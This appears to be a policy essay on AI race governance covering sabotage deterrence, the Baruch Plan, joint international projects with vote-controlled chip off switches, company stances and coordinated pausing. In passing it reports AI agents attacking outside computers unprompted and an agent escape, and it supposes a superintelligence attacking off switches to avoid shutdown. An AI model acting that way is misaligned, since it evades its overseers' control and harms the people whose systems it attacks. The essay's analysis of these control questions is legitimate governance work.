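Those missiles put pressure on Moscow without damaging anything. Sabotage has been less helpful to inspections. In June 2021 an attack damaged an Iranian centrifuge workshop and the international inspectors' cameras inside it. Iran removed the cameras, said it was investigating whether the saboteurs had used them, and did not agree to replacements until December. Iran had accepted strict inspections in 2015, five years after the discovery of the Stuxnet worm, but in return it got relief from sanctions that were crippling its economy. The sanctions and the relief probably explain that agreement better than Stuxnet does.

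Iraq is a more direct warning. Scher and colleagues cite the American and British bombing of December 1998, which followed Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors, as a precedent for their last resort. But after the bombing, Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years. American newspapers also reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Those reports gave every country inspected later reason to wonder whether inspections would be used to spy on it too.

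Threatening sabotage helps persuade a state to accept inspections only if accepting them makes it safer. Suppose a state that refuses inspectors faces a 30% chance of sabotage that would do 10 units of damage, for an expected loss of 3. If it lets them in, the chance falls to 10%, but sabotage would do twice the damage because the inspections reveal details of the site. The expected loss is then 2, so the state should accept. If the chance falls only to 20%, the expected loss is 4 and the state should refuse. So a government that wants inspections has to convince its rival that it will carry out sabotage if the rival refuses and won't if the rival agrees. Each act of sabotage makes the threat more credible but gives the rival more reason to doubt that agreeing will protect it.

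*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites the nuclear test measurements that the United States and the Soviet Union made together in 1988 to show that adversaries can cooperate on verification. But neither government was sabotaging the other's test sites at the time. MIRI adds that states would have to scrutinise any transparency they gained by coercion, and suggests combining threats with inducements such as a share of the benefits.

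Trade pressure may be a better way to start. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both sides. A government can restrict trade without knowing where its rival's data centres are, and can lift the restrictions the day its rival signs. But China can restrict trade too, as it did with rare earths in 2025.

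Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that rivals need some pressure to cooperate. The case for sabotage is weaker once talks are possible, because sabotage damages the confidence that inspections depend on. Governments could reserve it for a clear violation, which is roughly what the MIRI draft does.

### The Baruch Plan

Under joint development, rivals would instead build the dangerous technology together. The United States proposed something like this for atomic energy less than a year after Hiroshima.

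Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material, and would license and inspect the safer uses. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. The authority would also share peaceful technology. Punishment for violations would be certain, and no member of the Security Council could veto it.

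The Soviet Union replied five days later with its own plan, under which countries would ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. It objected to losing its veto in a body where America's friends had a majority, and to foreigners managing part of its economy. The order of events was also a problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States still had the bomb. The Americans tested two more bombs that July. The UN's atomic commission endorsed Baruch's plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

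Its failure is good evidence that a country in second place won't freeze its programme while the leader keeps its advantage until the end. The same problem would arise if the United States asked China to stop first, which fits what Goldstein and Salib say about China. Both sides of an AI agreement would need to make concessions at the same time, for example by switching off equal shares of their chips in stages.

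The failure of the Baruch Plan doesn't show whether fairer terms would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and may have wanted one whatever the Americans offered. The two countries did accept intrusive controls in 1987, but by then both had large arsenals and neither had a monopoly to protect. AI rivals may not get four decades to reach that point. But the leader in AI might lose control of its own system, which gives it a motive to accept controls that the United States lacked in 1946.

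### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954 to fund and run together. People use "CERN for AI" to describe several quite different plans. Some Europeans want a public laboratory to catch up with American companies. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a news report saying that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave a nod to a €100 billion version in July 2024. Other people want a shared laboratory for safety research. The most ambitious plans would give one international project the sole right to build the most advanced AI.

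Only the last kind would end the race. A European laboratory that caught up with the leaders would add another competitor. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies, along with international agreements on oversight. This partnership could stop the allies from racing each other, but China would not be part of it and might see it as a well-funded bid for dominance.

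An AI project would also need more secrecy than CERN, because it would have to guard its best models. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so members have little reason to steal from each other. ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, is a better guide to whether rivals can build something together. The United States, Russia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union are partners, and they have kept working together since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

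Countries can sometimes share the benefits of AI without building a joint laboratory. The NPT promises access to peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons, and an AI agreement could likewise promise computing time, access to the best permitted models or part of the profits. Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, is a useful precedent. An American company held 61% of it in 1964, but other countries gained larger shares as they used it more. In AI, shares based on use would favour rich countries, because they use the most computing power. Shares based on population would favour India and China, which the United States would resist.

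The share of the benefits a country would need depends on what it gives up. In Tan's model of the race, the follower has to receive almost half the benefits before it loses its reason to deploy first. A small share therefore won't satisfy China, but it might be very attractive to Brazil or Kenya, which have almost no chance of winning a race and would otherwise depend on whatever the winner chose to sell them.

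### A shared project with many off switches

A multi-sovereign version of MAIM would apply deterrence to the joint project. An international body would gather most of the world's frontier computing power in a few monitored sites far from cities and develop AI there for all its members. If a member misused the AI, the body would first restrict that member's access to the best models and then, in serious cases, to computing power.

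The members could also stop the body. In one version, about 30% of them could vote to switch off the chips, so a majority couldn't protect a dangerous project. If somebody took control of the body and the off switches failed, states with the means could still attack a site on their own.

The voting rule affects both the risk of a needless shutdown and the chance of a shutdown in a real emergency. Suppose there are 20 members and each has a 2% chance per year of trying to use the switch by mistake or out of spite. If any one of them could use it alone, there would be a 33% chance of a needless shutdown every year. If six had to agree and made their mistakes independently, the chance would be a few in a million. In a real emergency, the six-member vote would succeed 98% of the time if each member had a 50% chance of recognising the danger, but only 38% of the time if each had a 25% chance.

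The main advantage over ordinary MAIM is that members could shut the project down without destroying anything. Members that stopped the project over a false alarm could restart it a week later, which they couldn't do after a missile strike. They would also know what the project was doing, because their own officials would work there.

Any group large enough to use the switches could threaten to do so unless the others paid. Hackers could also attack the switches, which would be an obvious target for a superintelligence trying to avoid being turned off. The United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, would have to put its most valuable industry under switches that other countries could use without its consent. An American president would be unlikely to agree to this before a serious accident.

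### Objections to building it together

A single project would concentrate enormous power, and if a dictator or a small group of officials captured it, no rival could resist them. Supporters answer that the winner of a race would have the same power and fewer people watching. The American report that led to Baruch's plan proposed spreading the authority's plants among different countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no decisive advantage. Spreading AI sites among countries could offer the same protection, though each extra site would give thieves another target.

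Theft is a serious danger because a joint project has to employ people from rival countries. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. Pakistan then used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Some foreign plants now receive Urenco's technology as sealed machines that operators can run but not examine. An AI project could similarly let members use a model without giving them its files. They might still distil it by training another model on its outputs, but a thief would also need many chips, which the agreement is supposed to track.

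Joint projects can also be slow. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to work together on fusion in 1985, the ITER partners signed their agreement in 2006, and they now expect research to begin in 2034. At that speed, an AI project would be obsolete before it opened. Governments have sometimes moved faster. France proposed pooling its coal and steel industries with Germany's in May 1950, only five years after the Second World War, and the joint authority was at work by August 1952. A slow project is harmless if nobody else is racing, so the delay matters most if the members start building together before they have a way to stop everyone else from racing.

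States left outside might start their own projects or join together against the members. They would have less reason to if the joint project were open to any country that accepts inspections, and members could refuse to sell chips to those that stayed out. These measures should work well against small countries. They wouldn't work against China or the United States, which could each continue alone for years, so a joint project would be another competitor unless both of them joined.

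## What each assumption asks of AI companies

Until governments reach an agreement, AI companies largely decide for themselves how fast to build and what precautions to take. What they should do depends on which assumption about rivals is correct. The table compares three positions on five decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote mainly for governments, so the middle column is partly inferred from their plan.

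| Decision | Win the race | Deter by sabotage | Limit by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast to build | As fast as possible | Fast in ordinary AI, but without a recursion | Within limits that rivals also accept |
| How well to guard model weights (the files of a trained model) | As well as possible | Well enough to stop terrorists, but leaving the project open to disruption by states | Well, while admitting inspectors |
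| What to publish | Nothing that helps a rival | Evidence that people still direct the research, but no dangerous models | Safety findings, incidents and use of computing power |
| Whether to work with the military | Yes, to turn the lead into strength | Yes, but well away from frontier research | Only openly, and for permitted uses |
| Whether to let AI run research alone | As soon as it works | No, because rivals may attack | Only if monitors can follow it |

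The positions differ most on the last decision. A company that expects to win has a strong reason to start a recursion early, but under MAIM doing so risks sabotage.

Military work is harder to classify under either assumption. Chhabra (2025), who heads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that AI companies should put America's national security first. But early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist similar pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. A company that refuses alone may lose the contract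 without preventing the use it objected to.

These refusals probably don't reassure China much. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, points out that Anthropic kept supporting the American military during the war with Iran. A Chinese planner who sees a company supply an army at war will probably assume that the army would also get the company's superintelligence.

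Under MAIM, publishing a model's weights narrows the lead that frightens rivals, but it also makes the model available to terrorists and can't be undone. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic did not sign a public letter in favour of open-weight models. Willison (2026) reports that Dario Amodei responded by warning about authoritarian governments and cyberattacks, but added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban.

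### Security that keeps out terrorists and rivals alike

MAIM depends on rival states being able to see a dangerous project and stop it, but security against terrorists also hinders those states. Screening staff makes it harder for a criminal gang to place a thief in the company, but also harder for China to place someone who could report that AI had taken over the research. Fixing a software flaw that lets thieves copy a model may also prevent a rival state from sabotaging the model's training.

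Some measures prevent theft without protecting the project from sabotage. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy it over the network. The limit doesn't hide the building or protect its power supply. A company that wanted to follow MAIM would put most of its effort into measures like this, but would still have to fix its software and screen its staff.

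Amodei wants better security for another reason, to preserve the American lead. Beijing could easily see this as the hardening that Hendrycks and Khoja treat as a sign of belligerence. A company can offset that impression by letting outsiders watch its work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators such as METR access like an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. A Chinese official may not trust an American evaluator much, but a published finding that people still direct the research would be better evidence than a guess from satellite pictures.

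### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

Most leading AI companies warn that their product could be catastrophic, and many of their leaders justify building it by saying that someone else would build it anyway. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that year. A group that included Dario Amodei later left OpenAI, partly over safety, and started Anthropic. Musk started xAI in 2023 after years of criticising OpenAI. Each new company was supposed to be safer than the ones before it, but it also added another competitor.

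The argument needs four premises:

1. Others will build the technology whatever we do.
2. They will build it less safely, or use it worse.
3. If we take part, we have a real chance of getting there first or of making the others more careful.
4. That benefit is larger than the harm we do by speeding up the race.

A company might think the risk of catastrophe is 10% if it builds superintelligence first and 25% if anyone else does. If it has a 20% chance of being first, taking part lowers the overall risk by 3 percentage points, which is 20% of the 15-point difference. It should therefore take part if the extra competition adds less than 3 points of risk. If the competition adds 2 points, the company can honestly say that it makes the world safer, because the overall risk still falls by 1 point.

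If five evenly matched companies all reason this way, at most one can be right, because only one can be the safest. If they are equally careful, it makes no difference which one wins, and the four that joined after the first have together added 8 points of risk. They may all be sincere, because people know their own good intentions better than their rivals', so each company tends to overestimate how much safer it is.

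The argument is most convincing when a rival is certain to succeed soon, is clearly more reckless, and would not speed up in response to the newcomer. It is weakest for the leading company, because that company sets the pace for everyone else.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the third premise with what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that the method works best for a leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the tradeoff. That could be true, but nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

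When the rival is China, the first two premises are uncertain. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to strengthen many industries and don't aim to achieve AGI. This weakens the claim that China would build superintelligence anyway, although some Chinese companies openly want to. On the second premise, Amodei writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". Shultz replies that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers are less concerned, and that the recent misbehaviour of American models casts doubt on how carefully American companies are preventing these risks. The criticism of American companies is fair, especially since the most serious known escape involved OpenAI's agents.

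In *The Race to What?* (2026), Stefan Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming it would obey the Chinese government. This isn't quite right, because Amodei says China could dominate democracies militarily *if* it avoided the alignment risks. Bauschard also asks what China would have to lead in, by how much and for how long, before it could dominate anyone, and that question is harder to answer.

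The same fear of China also leads people to support opposite policies. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, argued against safety regulation in an essay that called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Amodei shares much of that fear but wants regulation. A company that expects someone worse to build advanced AI still has to decide how careful to be in the meantime.

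### How Amodei's position changed

In October 2024 Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in powerful AI by building quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then negotiate from military superiority, offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's strongest opponents would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to fight.

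After the success of DeepSeek in early 2025, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier, and that whether China kept up would depend on how many chips it could get. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he described AI as an existential risk but still thought slowing down was impossible because autocracies would carry on (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*). In May, Anthropic wrote that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task was not to squander their advantage.

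Anthropic's position began to shift in June. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. That month, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-moving Treebeard. But The Decoder found Cold War logic in the essay, because the cooperation he described was mainly an alliance of democracies that isolated themselves from autocracies.

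In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development because, they said, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

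Amodei went further on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up AI research and because OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Under his three-step plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

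Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers responded by endorsing a slower pace within nine hours. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that Musk posted "Dario is right" and Altman told OpenAI's employees that the company was considering slowing down. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the call.

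Only the first step bound Anthropic immediately. Puel notes that this was the first time a laboratory had committed itself to unilateral measures, but calls them modest. Evaluators alone don't slow development. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation that included risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" on AI that builds the next AI. Under these limits, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a 14-day version already applies inside Anthropic. If waiting were the only constraint, a company could go through 26 generations of models a year with a 14-day wait, but only four to six with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

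He still opposes a pause. In November he called it "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. As in his 2024 proposal, he wants democracies to lead, but he would now use some of that lead for safety.

### How much time the lead can buy

Shultz and Bauschard both report that Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more, China would overtake them. He also writes that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger, but the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in December. Unless the companies' private lead is much longer, the second step of his plan can't provide the time he wants.

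American companies could slow down more if Chinese progress depends on American progress. *America First*, a newsletter article, speculates that slowing American laboratories would also slow open models elsewhere, because their developers learn from American ones. Nobody has measured this effect well. If American companies had a three-month lead and Chinese progress did not depend on theirs, they could delay by three months before China caught up. If each month of American delay also delayed China by half a month, they could delay by six months. They could delay by a full year if each month of American delay delayed China by three quarters of a month.

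Amodei's other way to gain time is to hold China back with tighter chip restrictions, a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and better company security. These measures might lengthen the lead, but they make his third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with people openly trying to hold it back.

China's commerce ministry made this objection within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, although he had written it in a personal capacity. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said that Amodei wanted both China's cooperation and a wider American lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

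None of the leading Chinese developers appears to have answered publicly, but that doesn't show they would refuse. A Chinese company would take a risk by welcoming a plan its government had just denounced, and none can promise much without knowing whether it can buy chips next year.

Some Western critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, think the plan favours China. They would be right if American companies slowed by more than their lead and Chinese companies didn't slow at all, but Amodei's limit is meant to prevent this. Bauschard worries instead that if China expects the American lead to become overwhelming, it may act against Taiwan or American AI projects while it still can.

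### Self-interest and regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic.

The charge has some merit. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a large company a small share of its revenue, but they could ruin a start-up. A limit on the rate of progress could also keep companies in their current ranking, with Anthropic near the top. But Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies away from the frontier. A limit that applied only to the strongest models would restrict Anthropic before most of its competitors and give them time to catch up. Whether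 the law entrenched Anthropic would depend on where Congress set the threshold.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine but doesn't think the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei published the essay, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale, which went ahead in November. The sale brought in shareholders who expect growth, and they may resist a costly pause even if Amodei wants one.

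Karpf also objects to comparing embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. Banks listen to supervisors because a government can punish banks that don't, whereas a company that invites an evaluator in can ignore the findings or end the arrangement. This criticism applies more to the September commitment than to the November proposal, which would give the government power to block risky training.

Sincerity matters less if the commitment is enforceable. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. If true, this is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but a sincere chief executive can still be replaced by someone who doesn't share the commitment.

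### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic privately agreed to delay their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from and both companies would face less pressure to improve. A court might treat this as a cartel even if the companies said their goal was safety. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

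In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion has a precedent. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research arrangement to delay pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, much as AI companies might. They settled without admitting guilt.

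A broad exemption from competition law would be dangerous because companies allowed to discuss the pace of research could also discuss prices or agree to delay safety features. A narrower solution is for the government to set the limit, so that companies obey a law instead of making a private deal. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. Competition law is a good reason to involve the government, but it doesn't prevent every form of pacing.

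### "We'll slow down if you do"

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if others do. It suits a company that would like to slow down but fears being the only one. Companies already make conditional promises, but some let a company relax some of its safeguards if a competitor is less careful. In 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to do this if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies have clauses like that, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

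In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme that works the other way:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability and develop safeguards.
5. The developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

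A failed test triggers the pause, so nobody has to decide during a crisis whether to be the first to stop. But a developer that fails a test also stops its competitors, which could tempt one that is behind to fail on purpose. Counting only failures by models at or near the frontier would make this harder. The scheme also depends on honest testing, and developers would have a strong incentive to hide a failure that would stop the whole industry.

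Alaga and Schuett describe pauses that range from voluntary ones under public pressure to ones required by law. In between, developers could sign a contract or use a single auditor to test everyone's models. The auditor could announce that a model had failed without giving competitors its technical details.

Companies also need a way to get started, because if each promises to slow down only after the others do, none will. The Paris climate agreement avoided this problem by taking effect only once at least 55 countries, with at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. AI companies could similarly sign a commitment that took effect once companies with, say, 90% of frontier computing power had signed. A company would lose little by signing if too few others did. But if the 90% included Chinese companies, they would probably need their government's permission.

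The more companies an agreement needs, the more reliable each has to be. If five companies must all hold back and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is 59%, just short of the 60% that a state needed in the earlier worked example. Embedded evaluators could raise confidence by checking that each company had stopped the work it had agreed to stop, as long as they could also see all of its computing power.

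A company would also need to lose something if it broke its promise. It could deposit money with an independent body and forfeit it if the auditor found a violation. As with penalties between states, losing the deposit wouldn't deter a company that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the auditor would need a way to stop the work, such as a court order.

The commitment also needs rules for ending it. If a company outside the agreement comes close to the frontier, the members will want to resume, and a fixed notice period would let the others prepare instead of racing at the first rumour. Somebody other than the companies should decide whether the condition has been met. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if the project came close to building AGI first, but OpenAI left itself to judge when that had happened,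 and it has kept competing with Anthropic.
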